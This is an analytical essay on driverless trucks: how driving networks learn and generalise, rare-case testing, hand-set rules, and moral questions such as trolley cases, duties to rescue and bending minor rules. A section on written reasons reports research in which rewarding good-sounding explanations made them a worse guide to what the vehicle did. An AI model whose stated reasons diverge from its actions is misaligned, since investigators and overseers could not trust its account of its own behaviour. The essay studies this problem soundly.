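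FreightWaves contrasts these failures with the slower and more careful approach of truck developers. Part of the difference is that trucks encounter fewer stopped school buses, because children don't board them on interstates. But Aurora's driverless trucks also use surface streets, where they can encounter a stopped school bus, and a loaded truck that sets off too early would need much more room than a taxi to stop for a child.

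## Can a system that learned to drive handle a case nobody wrote down?

No traffic code specifies how small a gap a truck may merge into, or whether a car that has slowed slightly is making room for it. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, used changing lanes as an example of a task too complex for a simple set of logical statements. Developers therefore let software learn these judgements from examples, and hope it will also handle situations that neither the rules nor the examples cover.

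### Learning from recorded driving

The simplest method is imitation learning. Engineers record what a vehicle's sensors detect and what a skilled driver does next. A neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, uses the sensor data to produce a path for the next few seconds. A training program compares that path with the driver's, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over a huge number of recordings. If the drivers left extra room for motorcycles, the network will usually do so too, although nobody wrote that rule.

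Good drivers rarely get into bad positions, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover. If a network trained to imitate them lets a truck drift half a metre towards the shoulder, its next path may be worse. Reinforcement learning helps by having the network drive in a simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties for what happens and adjusts to increase its reward. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this loop and a slower one around it, in which software flags poor driving in the fleet's logs and the company turns better alternatives into training data.

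Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how Aurora's system learns to score the manoeuvres it proposes. Training adjusts the scores until the manoeuvres that expert drivers chose come out as the most probable. In the usual form of this method, the probability of a manoeuvre with score r is

P = eʳ / (sum of eʳ over all the proposals)

If dropping back scores 2, merging now scores 1 and braking hard scores 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the expert merged, training raises the score for merging in similar scenes.

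### Why the recordings contain so few rare cases

Most driving is uneventful. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes, such as animals on the road or a uniformed person directing traffic. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 searched.

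At the same rate, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) would contain about 60,000 rare miles, and Aurora's 440,000 would contain about 130. Aurora also learns from miles with a human driver, and interstates differ from city streets, but the gap is large enough that a truck developer can't rely on its own driverless miles for rare examples.

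Beyond a certain point, more recordings of ordinary driving add little. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA trained a small driving network on collections of different sizes. Increasing the collection from 100,000 clips to 500,000 cut the average error from 1.11 metres to 0.88, but increasing it to 2 million cut the error by less than another centimetre. A larger network with more training might have gained more from the extra clips.

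Recordings also leave out some of the best decisions. A trucker who parks before a dust storm isn't recorded driving through it, so the recordings of storms come from drivers who kept going. A network that learns only from these may become good at driving through dust without learning when to avoid it.

### What counts as generalising

A network generalises when it behaves well in a case outside its training examples. This is fairly easy if the difference is small, such as a broken-down van ten metres further along than any in the recordings. It is harder when familiar things appear in a new combination, such as rain, roadworks and a police officer at night.

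When the driving data contain nothing similar to a situation, developers try to draw on knowledge from elsewhere. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so software that looks only for free space could drive past. Waymo's foundation model, a large network that the company adapts to several tasks, has a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data into a picture of the surroundings. A slower component, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images and can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Gemini's training data extend far beyond driving and presumably include many descriptions of fires.

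These models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller networks to copy them. A smaller copy can match the original on ordinary scenes but do worse on rare ones. Waymo doesn't give figures for how often the slower component recognises a scene like the fire, or how often the car then responds well.

### A model that writes down its reason

Some models, called vision-language-action models, produce both a path and a written reason for it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 uses images from two front cameras and two seconds of the vehicle's recent motion. It first generates a short explanation, for example that the vehicle is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then refines random numbers, in a few steps, into an acceleration and a steering curvature for each tenth of a second over about the next six seconds.

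The cycle takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, 70 of which go to writing the reason. A truck at 65 mph covers about two metres in 70 milliseconds, so the delay is tolerable. The six-second horizon is a bigger limitation, because deciding whether to cross a mountain pass requires thinking hours ahead.

To teach the model to give reasons, NVIDIA prepared 700,000 clips with written explanations. Annotators watched the two seconds before a decision and noted what might matter. Then they watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a reason for it. Other AI models, such as GPT-5, did most of this work, and people wrote or checked roughly a tenth. Because the procedure did not include asking the drivers, the model learned to give the reason an observer would find convincing, which may not be the driver's.

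The list of decisions includes briefly crossing a lane line to get round a blockage, but annotators also had to discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving. A strict annotator might discard a clip of a trucker crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, even though the model is supposed to learn this kind of judgement.

### Two sets of tests on rare scenes

NVIDIA tested whether the written reasons improve driving by comparing the system with a version that trained on the same clips but produced only a path. Each version proposed six paths in difficult recorded scenes, and NVIDIA measured how far the closest path was from the one the human driver took. The average distance was 0.99 metres without reasons and 0.87 with them.

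NVIDIA then tested both versions in simulations of 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The version without reasons left the drivable area in 17% of scenes and the version with reasons in 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so that difference may be due to chance. The other road users followed their recorded movements and could not react to the vehicle. NVIDIA also ignored anything that happened after the vehicle strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, so the test could not assess an unusual solution such as turning round.

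NVIDIA drove a test vehicle through city traffic without human intervention. NVIDIA didn't report how far the vehicle went or how many rare events it met, and didn't mention testing a truck.

Xu and colleagues used 4,021 scenes, all recorded, and again none came from a truck as far as the paper shows. For some of the scenes, trained raters looked at a critical moment and scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. On that basic scale, a near miss loses no more points than an illegal line crossing, though raters could deduct more when several faults occurred together.

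A model's path earns a rater's score r if it stays within a set distance of the path the rater scored. Beyond that, its score is

r × 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is the model's deviation divided by the distance allowed. A path that deviates by 1.2 times the allowed distance from one rated 10 scores about 6.3. The lowest possible score is 4, even for a model that turns right when every rated path turns left.

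A simple model from Waymo scored 7.14 on an internal set of rare scenes. Its score rose to 7.22 with training on examples from the new collection, to 7.30 with images from all the cameras, and to 7.39 when it sampled several answers. In the public competition, a model called Poutine, which also writes out its reasoning, scored 7.99, while a much lighter model without written reasoning scored 7.54. Poutine had received the raters' scores as its reward in training, so part of its lead may come from training for this particular test. The scoring is also limited, because a good path that no rater thought of gets the same 4 as a terrible one.

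### Why copying the human path is a weak test

Many tests only measure the distance between a model's path and the one a human drove, so a dangerous path can score better than a safe one. Suppose there is a mattress in the middle of the lane, and half of all drivers pass two metres to its left while the other half pass two metres to its right. A model that always goes left has a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. A model that drives straight into the mattress is always two metres off, so its average is only 4.

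NVIDIA's measure avoids this problem by counting only the best of six paths the model proposes. But a truck has to choose one of them. NVIDIA found that the path its model rated most likely had an average error of 2.12 metres before further training, more than double the error of the best of six.

A model can do well on such tests without sensing the road. Xu and colleagues point out that on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, programs have scored well just by extending the car's recent motion. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed or scrambled the images that one driving model received. The model relied on the images to different degrees in recorded scenes and in a simulator where its actions affected what happened next. Some changes to the images barely affected its driving,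 while others significantly affected safety.

A recorded path also doesn't show whether the driver was wise or lucky. Someone who crosses an icy bridge at 65 mph and arrives safely leaves a smooth path for the network to copy. In the Waymo competition, one model's paths were among the closest to the human drivers' paths, but raters scored it lower than most other models. Human raters are a better guide because they can mark down a lucky driver, though they still judge from a recording and don't face the consequences.

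### Creating rare cases in a simulator

Developers can simulate situations that rarely occur on the road. Waabi builds virtual copies of real roads from sensor recordings, and its engineers can add or move vehicles to make a scene dangerous. Waymo can use a text prompt to change the weather or time of day in a recorded scene, and its software generates matching camera images and lidar data. Torc, a truck developer, also uses generative AI to create scenes for training and testing.

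A simulator lets the network crash repeatedly without hurting anybody. It can also combine things that no vehicle has yet met together. But simulated snow may look convincing even if the tyres don't grip as real ones would, or an empty trailer swings out at the wrong moment. The network can also practise only the types of event that its designers think of or their software generates.

Training a network on too many rare cases can make it overestimate how often they happen. Suppose that in training scenes a person steps out from behind half of all parked vans, while on the road this happens once in 1,000. A shadow under the van is 20 times as likely if somebody is behind it. On the road, a shadow means about a 2% chance of a person, but a network trained on those scenes would calculate 95% and brake for nearly every shadow. Engineers can correct for this by giving the artificial scenes less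 weight, provided they know how rare the event is.

Somebody must also decide what the right response is. When Aurora has no useful example from an expert driver, its annotators label simulated situations, and the system can learn from judgements about which of two options is better. For a van broken down on a two-lane road, an annotator has to choose between waiting and crossing the line, as an engineer does when ranking rules. The network may then apply that choice to thousands of similar scenes that the annotator never saw.

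### Does the written reason explain the driving?

A written reason would be very useful to a crash investigator if it were what made the vehicle act. But it may be only a plausible explanation that accompanies a path the network chose on other grounds. This is possible in Alpamayo because, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the network that generates the path uses the camera images as well as the written reason, so it could largely disregard the reason.

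NVIDIA tried to use reinforcement learning to make the model's reasons match its path. The table shows the results of rewarding different things. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5, and the third column shows how well the reason matched the path, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What NVIDIA rewarded | Grade for the reason | Match with the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
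| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Good reasons that match the path | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| The same, plus safe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the system only for giving good reasons, those reasons became a worse guide to what the vehicle would do. Also rewarding it for matching its actions to its reasons solved that problem but did little for safety, which improved clearly only when NVIDIA rewarded it directly.

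Even a close match between a model's written reason and its planned path doesn't prove that the reason caused the path, since both could follow from the same images. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLADriveBench*, using a car simulator and replacing a model's written reason while leaving the images unchanged. In a model called ORION, inserting one of its own reasons for braking shortened the planned path over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text's effect therefore had little to do with its meaning, even though ORION's reasons agreed with its driving in at least 74% of cases.

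Alpamayo v1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, did much better. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason about a car ahead when the road was empty, within six seconds the vehicle was about 20 metres behind where it would normally have been. They caution that the effect is probably an upper bound. The simulator's images looked different from the real footage the model had learned from, which may have made it depend more on the text.

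The objection is right about some models but not all, and researchers can test whether it applies to a given model. But when a reason does control the driving, a false one can make the truck brake for something that isn't there.

### Checking a network nobody can read

When Waymo's cars passed school buses, engineers could trace the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking other vehicles. But a network with billions of numbers may have no single feature that causes a fault, and training it to fix one behaviour can change others. Urmson warned that developers who rely on an end-to-end system, in which one network handles everything from sensors to steering, would be stuck playing "whack-a-mole", adding a patch for each new mistake.

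Aurora's answer is an approach it calls "Verifiable AI". The company writes traffic rules into the system as invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as stopping at a red light. The system learns the rest of its driving from expert drivers. Some invariants apply when the system proposes manoeuvres, so that it considers only paths a truck could physically drive. Others apply when it ranks those manoeuvres, such as a rule against avoiding one collision by causing another. Bagnell writes that many invariants exist for very rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down an interstate, because expert drivers may never have faced one.

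Torc similarly surrounds its learned software with fixed rules and keeps perception, prediction and planning separate so that engineers can inspect what each part produces. Waabi relies on end-to-end learning, according to FreightWaves. Aurora says it built and tested its own end-to-end systems before rejecting them, but it also has a commercial interest in its alternative. In practice the approaches overlap. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's commercial fleet runs a model trained end to end, and Waymo adds a separate layer of software that checks each path before the car follows it.

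Fixed limits make part of the system's behaviour checkable, but they have two weaknesses. First, they depend on perception. Bagnell acknowledges that a rule against leaving the roadway needs a meaningful notion of "roadway". Under snow, the edge may be impossible to find. Second, a limit that stops the network from doing something bizarre can also block an unusual but correct action, and firm rules are most likely to be wrong in rare cases. A police officer may wave the truck through a red light, and Xu and colleagues note that a vehicle might reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an emergency.

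Inspecting the separate parts doesn't reveal everything either. Waymo's components pass each other lists of objects, which an engineer can check, but also long strings of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. If a car behaves oddly even though the object list is correct, the explanation may lie in those numbers. Developers still need evidence from large amounts of driving to show that the whole system is safe.

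### Confident mistakes and unfamiliar scenes

A network in an unfamiliar situation still produces an answer, and that answer may look as certain as any other. The formula for ranking manoeuvres gives each one a probability based only on how its score compares with the others. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the best option a probability of 67%, and so do scores of −98, −99 and −100. The best option can therefore get a high probability even when every option is terrible.

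Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software on Waymo's cars, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Developers reply that a separate check can catch a bad path before the vehicle follows it. Such a check works well if the path leads into a wall, but less well for the burning vehicle, because a path past it may break no rule and hit nothing.

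The system could also try to detect that a scene is unfamiliar. One method trains several networks on the same recordings from different starting points. The networks usually agree on ordinary scenes and tend to disagree on strange ones, though they can share a mistake that comes from the recordings. Another method compares the network's internal description of the scene with those from training and raises an alarm if none is close. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests that a model's written reasons could support checks during driving, for instance by showing that the model is speeding up when it has given a reason to stop.

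Every such detector makes two kinds of error. Suppose that three miles in every 10,000 are truly unusual, as in Waymo's logs. A sensitive detector catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary miles. A less sensitive one catches only 60% but raises a false alarm on just 0.1%. These rates are assumed. Over 10,000 miles, the results are:

| Detector | Unusual miles caught | Unusual miles missed | False alarms |
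|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2.7 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Less sensitive | 1.8 | 1.2 | 10 |

With the sensitive detector, only about one alarm in 38 is genuine, and a truck would have roughly two false alarms on each 219-mile run between Dallas and Houston. The sensitive setting avoids 0.9 misses but adds 90 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss does at least 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

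That ratio depends on what the truck does after an alarm. If it slows by 10 mph and alerts the operations centre, a false alarm delays the truck by a few seconds and takes up some of a specialist's time. If it stops on the shoulder, every false alarm leaves a truck parked beside fast traffic. A sensible design would slow the truck at the first alarm and stop it only if the alarm persists. Even then, a dust storm could set off alarms in every truck on the route and overwhelm the remote staff.

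In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, false alarms kept Alpamayo v1.5 from finishing a suburban route without traffic in any of four attempts. It reported speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it got stuck. When the researchers replaced its reasons with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. That was safe only because they knew the road was empty. A truck that brakes hard for an imaginary animal on an interstate could be hit from behind, but a truck that ignores its own warnings will eventually hit a real animal.

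Some dangers look familiar. Black ice resembles a wet road, which is one of the most common sights in the recordings. The woman waving beside the ditch is another example, because the data may include plenty of pedestrians, parked cars and winter evenings. A detector that looks for strange images would probably not flag her, even though it is hard to decide what the truck should do for her.

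## Which moral questions do these cases raise?

The woman waving beside the ditch is a hard case because somebody has to decide how much a truck should do to help her and how much danger to other drivers is acceptable. Philosophers and journalists have written far more about a rarer event, in which a vehicle is certain to kill someone and its software determines who.

### A crash with a choice of victims

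The idea goes back to a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. In it, the brakes of a trolley, or tram, fail, and the driver can either stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another and kill one. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues turned this kind of choice into an online game about self-driving cars.

In one scene of the game, a car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside. Players see 13 such scenes in a session and click on the outcome they prefer in each. The game varies nine things: whether the possible victims are people or pets, how many there are, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians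 are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them.

Players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the other factors. Players most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than old characters', so when players had to choose between young and old, the young survived about three times in four. Players also had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

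Among the nearly half a million players who answered questions about themselves, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices. Nationality mattered more, and the 130 countries with enough players fell into three groups with distinct patterns of choices.

Some of these preferences conflict with official advice, such as a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal that software should never choose between victims by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a vehicle first sacrifices children, though they don't argue that governments must follow the public. Their warning is useful politically, but it isn't a reason to think the players were right, since the same data would also support sparing executives before homeless people. The players were also volunteers who had found a website, so even the national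 results describe those volunteers rather than whole populations.

One of the nine factors, the protection of passengers, does not apply when nobody is in the truck. If the truck can avoid a pedestrian by driving into a concrete barrier, the company loses only the truck and its freight. The choice becomes hard again if an 80,000-pound truck might break through the barrier into oncoming traffic.

### Are such cases any use?

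In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) sets out and tries to answer the main objections to trolley cases. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, for example, doubts that the choice in these cases could arise, because a vehicle going too fast to stop would probably also lack the control to choose, while a slower one could usually stop.

A rough calculation for a truck largely supports him. At 65 mph on a dry road, a loaded truck needs about 135 metres to stop. If it can take a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² without tipping over, it needs about 77 metres to move over one lane, including half a second to react. The truck can only brake if a person appears less than 77 metres ahead, and it can stop in time if the distance is more than 135 metres. It could swerve but not stop only if the person appears between those distances, a range of 58 metres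 or about two seconds of driving. Even then, it faces a choice of victims only if somebody is also in the next lane.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, two other philosophers whom Keeling discusses, object that trolley cases leave out too much. The driver in Foot's story knows exactly who will die, while a real vehicle has only probabilities, which they think require a different kind of reasoning. The stories also omit who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out that the creators of the Moral Machine acknowledged the problem of certainty in their own game, which treated every character and every death as 100% certain. Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez argue, more practically, that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that trolley dilemmas are very unlikely to help engineers build vehicles that do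 so better.

Keeling replies that a case can be informative even if it never happens. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet engineers learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law. In the same way, an imaginary crash can test a moral principle. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An automated vehicle can either brake and let him hit and kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the vehicle would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks that this demands too much and that braking is permissible. If so, it matters morally whether a vehicle does harm or merely allows it.

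He answers the objection about risk with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, which scores an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

expected value = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome and u₁ is its moral value. The probabilities are uncertain in real driving, but someone must still decide what the moral values are, and Keeling argues that trolley cases help with that decision.

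His answer works as a defence of the method but also shows how little the method can settle. Suppose that braking leaves a 30% chance that the motorcyclist will kill a pedestrian, while driving into him has a 10% chance of killing him. If a death the vehicle causes counts k times as heavily as one it allows, it should drive into him only if 0.1k is less than 0.3, which means k is below 3. The original story suggests that k is more than 1, but engineers can't work out from it whether k is 2 or 4, which they would need to know to program the vehicle.

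*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which people programmed a vehicle to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury also affected their choices. The Moral Machine's results concern deaths that were certain, so they may be a poor guide to what the same people would want when injury is only possible.

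Philosophers still disagree about whether the trolley problem is a useful comparison for these cases, as Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that critics of the comparison would have to identify a difference that prevents conclusions about one kind of case from applying to the other. For trucks, the more pressing objection is that the famous cases draw attention away from common ones. Awad and colleagues themselves note that vehicles will more often have to distribute a risk of harm than choose between certain deaths.

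### Late freight and stopped trucks

Every delivery puts other people at some risk, and driving faster usually increases it. On the 219-mile run between Dallas and Houston, a truck that slows from 65 to 55 mph in light rain arrives 37 minutes later. Suppose the delay costs the carrier $50 and the lower speed prevents one death in every 2 million runs. Slowing down then costs $100 million per life saved. The US transport department values preventing a death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety measures, so by that standard the truck should stay at 65 mph. If slowing down in heavier rain prevents one death in every 100,000 runs, the cost per life saved falls to $5 million, and by the same standard the truck should slow down.

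This sum leaves out who takes the risk. A human trucker who hurries through the rain may die in a crash. When the cab is empty, the carrier gets the $50 and people in other vehicles take all the physical danger. A defender could reply that everyone benefits from cheap freight and that drivers constantly endanger one another. Empty trucks also provide cheap freight, but the argument from shared danger is weaker for them, because a family in a car endangers nobody in an empty cab. Empty trucks aren't necessarily more dangerous, but a driver's fear of crashing no longer restrains the carrier, so regulators have more reason to set a limit.

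A stopped truck can also endanger other people. Suppose a company programs its trucks to pull over whenever their software's confidence is low. Every 1,000 stops prevent one crash that would have been the truck's fault, but two motorists run into parked trailers. More people get hurt, yet the company's record improves because the motorists are normally at fault. The mechanics and police officers who come to a stranded truck are in danger too. A fair policy would count all these people's injuries equally, whoever was legally at fault.

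### A stranger in a blizzard

The case of the woman beside the ditch raises the opposite problem, because she is in danger before the truck arrives. Suppose it is now snowing heavily and rescuers are 90 minutes away.

In most American states, drivers involved in the crash usually have a duty to stop and give aid, but a passing driver has no legal duty to help her. Minnesota and Vermont are among the exceptions. Minnesota's law covers a person at the scene who knows that somebody is in grave physical danger, and calling for help can be enough to satisfy it. Germany and France also make it a crime not to help when a person could do so safely.

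These laws don't fit an empty truck well. A remote specialist who sees the woman on video knows about her but isn't at the scene. The federal highway bill would give the manufacturer only those duties of a human driver that concern real-time driving, which probably don't include rescuing a stranger.

The moral duty is stronger than the legal one. Keeling's examples of what morality requires include saving someone from severe harm when doing so takes little personal sacrifice. A human trucker who stopped might lose an hour and would have some reason to fear a robbery. When a driverless truck stops, no driver is at risk and a thief can take only the freight. Theft is still a concern. Morton, Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the social and ethical implications of autonomous vehicle technologies*, ask what would stop criminals from halting a driverless truck with traffic cones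 and unloading it. A carrier might therefore want its trucks to ignore anyone who tries to wave them down. But that policy would put freight ahead of people in danger, and the usual excuse for driving past, fear for one's own safety, would no longer apply.

Danger to other motorists is a better reason not to stop. Foot distinguished a negative duty not to harm people from a positive duty to help them, and thought the negative duty was generally stronger. Suppose that stopping for five minutes on this road has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal crash, and that a death the truck causes counts ten times as much as one it fails to prevent. The truck should stop if doing so reduces the woman's chance of dying by more than 1 in 1,000. If her clothes are wet and her engine is dead, her chance of dying without help might be 1 in 50, and the truck should stop. If she can wait in a warm car, it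 might be 1 in 5,000, and the truck should report her position and drive on. If both kinds of death counted equally, the truck should stop even when she has a warm car.

A human driver could lower the window and find out which situation she was in. A driverless truck could do some of this if the company had fitted a microphone and loudspeaker. Alphonse Maddin's cousin noticed over the phone that his speech was slurred, so a specialist might recognise from the woman's voice that she was dangerously cold. The truck could also stop at a wider place further on, send its exact position to the emergency services, and let her wait in a heated cab until they arrived. Einride's trucks have no cab, so they couldn't shelter her. No driverless truck could lift an injured passenger out of the back seat of her car.

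If driverless trucks replace people who would have stopped, the woman loses possible rescuers. Suppose ten trucks an hour use the road at night and half their drivers would stop. She waits 12 minutes on average. If nine of the ten trucks are empty and none of those stops, the average wait is two hours. It may seem unfair to blame a truck's operator for failing to do what an empty truck can't do, and one empty truck that drives past leaves her no worse off than an empty road would. But a company that runs most of the trucks on a remote road has a stronger duty to equip them to help than a company that runs only one, because it replaces more of the drivers who might have stopped.

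### Bending a minor rule

Most moral decisions on the road are less dramatic. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025), a study from North Carolina State University, surveyed philosophers about two everyday trips. It tested the agent-deed-consequence model, a theory that people judge an action by the person's character, what the person does and how it turns out.

The researchers recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, through a mailing list and university departments in the United States and Canada. They had 274 participants after removing incomplete and careless answers. In one story, a parent is driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up to beat the red light, and either arrives on time or has a minor accident. In the other story, a man taking his mother's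 cat to the vet either obeys or ignores a stop sign. Each story had eight versions, and each participant read one version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

Obeying the rule raised the rating by 2.7 points on average, more than good character or a good outcome did. A good driver who obeyed the rule scored 7.8, while one who broke it scored 4.6, almost the same as a bad driver who obeyed it, at 4.7. The participants' preferred moral theory did not significantly affect how they weighed the three factors. The story about the cat explained very little of the variation in ratings, so the evidence comes mainly from the school run.

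In NC State's press release about the survey, *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, the philosopher Veljko Dubljević claimed that philosophers of every school had reached the same conclusions and that "we can generalize the findings". This went too far, because failing to find a difference between groups doesn't prove that they agree, especially when only 37 participants were in the group that puts duties first.

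*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, gives a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers tested 457 professional ethicists, about half with written stories and half with computer-generated video. They also showed 146 students video on a 360-degree screen, with extra scenes such as a cow crossing the road in front of a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital. The table shows how many points each factor added to the rating. For the students, it uses their personal ratings rather than their ratings of what society would accept.

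| Participants and format | Good character | Obeying the rule | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274 philosophers, text (2025) | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.1 |
| 231 ethicists, text (2026) | +1.1 | −1.4 | +2.0 |
| 226 ethicists, video (2026) | +3.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| 146 students, 360° video (2026) | +3.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |

Good character raised the rating every time. But ethicists who read nearly the same text as the philosophers in the 2025 survey preferred drivers who broke the rule. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have seen the violations as mere breaches of convention. That is plausible for the school run, because most American states let drivers enter a junction on yellow. Engineers can't yet use these surveys to decide how much weight a truck should give to a minor rule.

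The surveys also concern human drivers. Software has no character in the same sense, although Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may see kindness or aggression in how a vehicle accelerates and brakes. A closer equivalent may be the company's reason for allowing a violation. Crossing a solid line to make way for an ambulance seems better than crossing it to save ten minutes, even if the truck moves the same way. The participants also knew how each trip ended, whereas an ADS has to decide beforehand, when a lucky violation and a disastrous one may look identical.

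### What professional drivers say

Truckers have faced these decisions, but few researchers have asked them about it. For *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues (2022) interviewed four American truckers and five American Uber or Lyft drivers between December 2019 and March 2020. Safety came up in every interview. The truckers mentioned the weather seven times and the other drivers once.

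One trucker, whom the researchers call David, could imagine driverless trucks in Texas or Nebraska within 10 to 15 years, but not in the whiteouts of Colorado or Wyoming. Driverless freight began in Texas about five years later, sooner than he had expected. An earlier version of the study, *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2021), includes more of the drivers' comments. "Anthony" thought the technology could sense a pedestrian or an obstacle, but he was more worried about what it would do next. "Christina" asked what a computer would do if the truck ahead burst a tyre and scattered debris, and who would be accountable for its mistakes.

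The British study by Morton and colleagues combined a discussion among 25 participants on TruckNet, an online forum for truckers, with eight interviews at a truck stop. One driver called mounting the pavement "a routine issue", because British roads often leave a large truck no other way through. Drivers said they negotiated such manoeuvres with hazard lights, hand signals or a conversation, and they doubted a driverless truck could do the same. They also complained about the automatic emergency brakes they already had. When a car slipped into the gap ahead to reach an exit, the brakes sometimes came on hard needlessly, and many drivers switched them off in cities or on busy roads.

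A larger survey of American owner-operators, truckers who run their own vehicles, had similar results. In *Driverless-truck tech*, Dills reports that 56% of the trade magazine readers who responded were most concerned about a disastrous accident or a malicious remote takeover. One reader asked whether a driverless truck would check that the load on a flatbed was still secure.

These studies are useful for finding problems that engineers may have missed. One trucker's account of mounting a pavement shows that it happens, but not how often. Even if the four American truckers had been a random sample and had all agreed on something, the true share of truckers who agreed could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Dubljević and colleagues defend their sample by citing research in which six interviews uncovered about 80% of the themes, but they interviewed only four truckers. That research also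 concerns the range of opinions, not how common each one is.

The participants weren't a random sample either. They had answered a flyer, joined a forum discussion or agreed to talk at a truck stop, and many had jobs to protect. Their accounts may still be accurate, and their experience of bad roads is real, but that experience doesn't settle whether a practice such as mounting the pavement is right. Pedestrians are most at risk when a truck does this, and neither study included interviews with them.

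## Could any set of rules replace a driver's judgement?

British truckers mount the pavement when they have no other way through a street, and an engineer could write a rule that lets a driverless truck do the same. The rule might require that there be no other route and nobody on the pavement. A critic would soon find exceptions, such as thin paving over a cellar or a school door that is about to open. The engineer could add these to the rule, and the critic would look for more. Codifiability is the claim that this exchange eventually ends, because a finite set of rules can state in full what good judgement would decide.

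For more than two thousand years, philosophers have given reasons to doubt that any set of rules could replace judgement. Most of them were thinking about courts or personal conduct, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to driverless trucks.

### Cases that lawmakers did not foresee

Aristotle argued in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC, that laws are general, but that on some matters no general statement is right every time. Lawmakers therefore settle for what is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When a case arises that they did not provide for, a fair person corrects the law by deciding as the lawmakers would have if they had been present. Aristotle called this correction equity and compared it to the lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

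Suppose a trucker has driven for 11 hours, the federal limit, and has parked on an exit ramp to sleep. Two hours later a snowplough driver needs the ramp and asks him to move. The limit exists to keep exhausted people off the road, but the regulators who wrote it would surely have let him drive a few hundred yards to a car park. FMCSA's 2018 guidance partly corrects this by letting an off-duty driver move the truck when a safety official asks. But a plough driver may not count as a safety official, so the guidance needs correcting too.

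Aristotle thought lawmakers were right to speak generally, and he blamed the errors in their rules on the variety of human affairs. Once a case is known, anyone can put the correction into words. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can write a complete list of rules in advance, but it doesn't show that some good decisions are impossible to state. Being able to state a correction afterwards is little help to a truck's engineers, who have to finish the software before the case arises.

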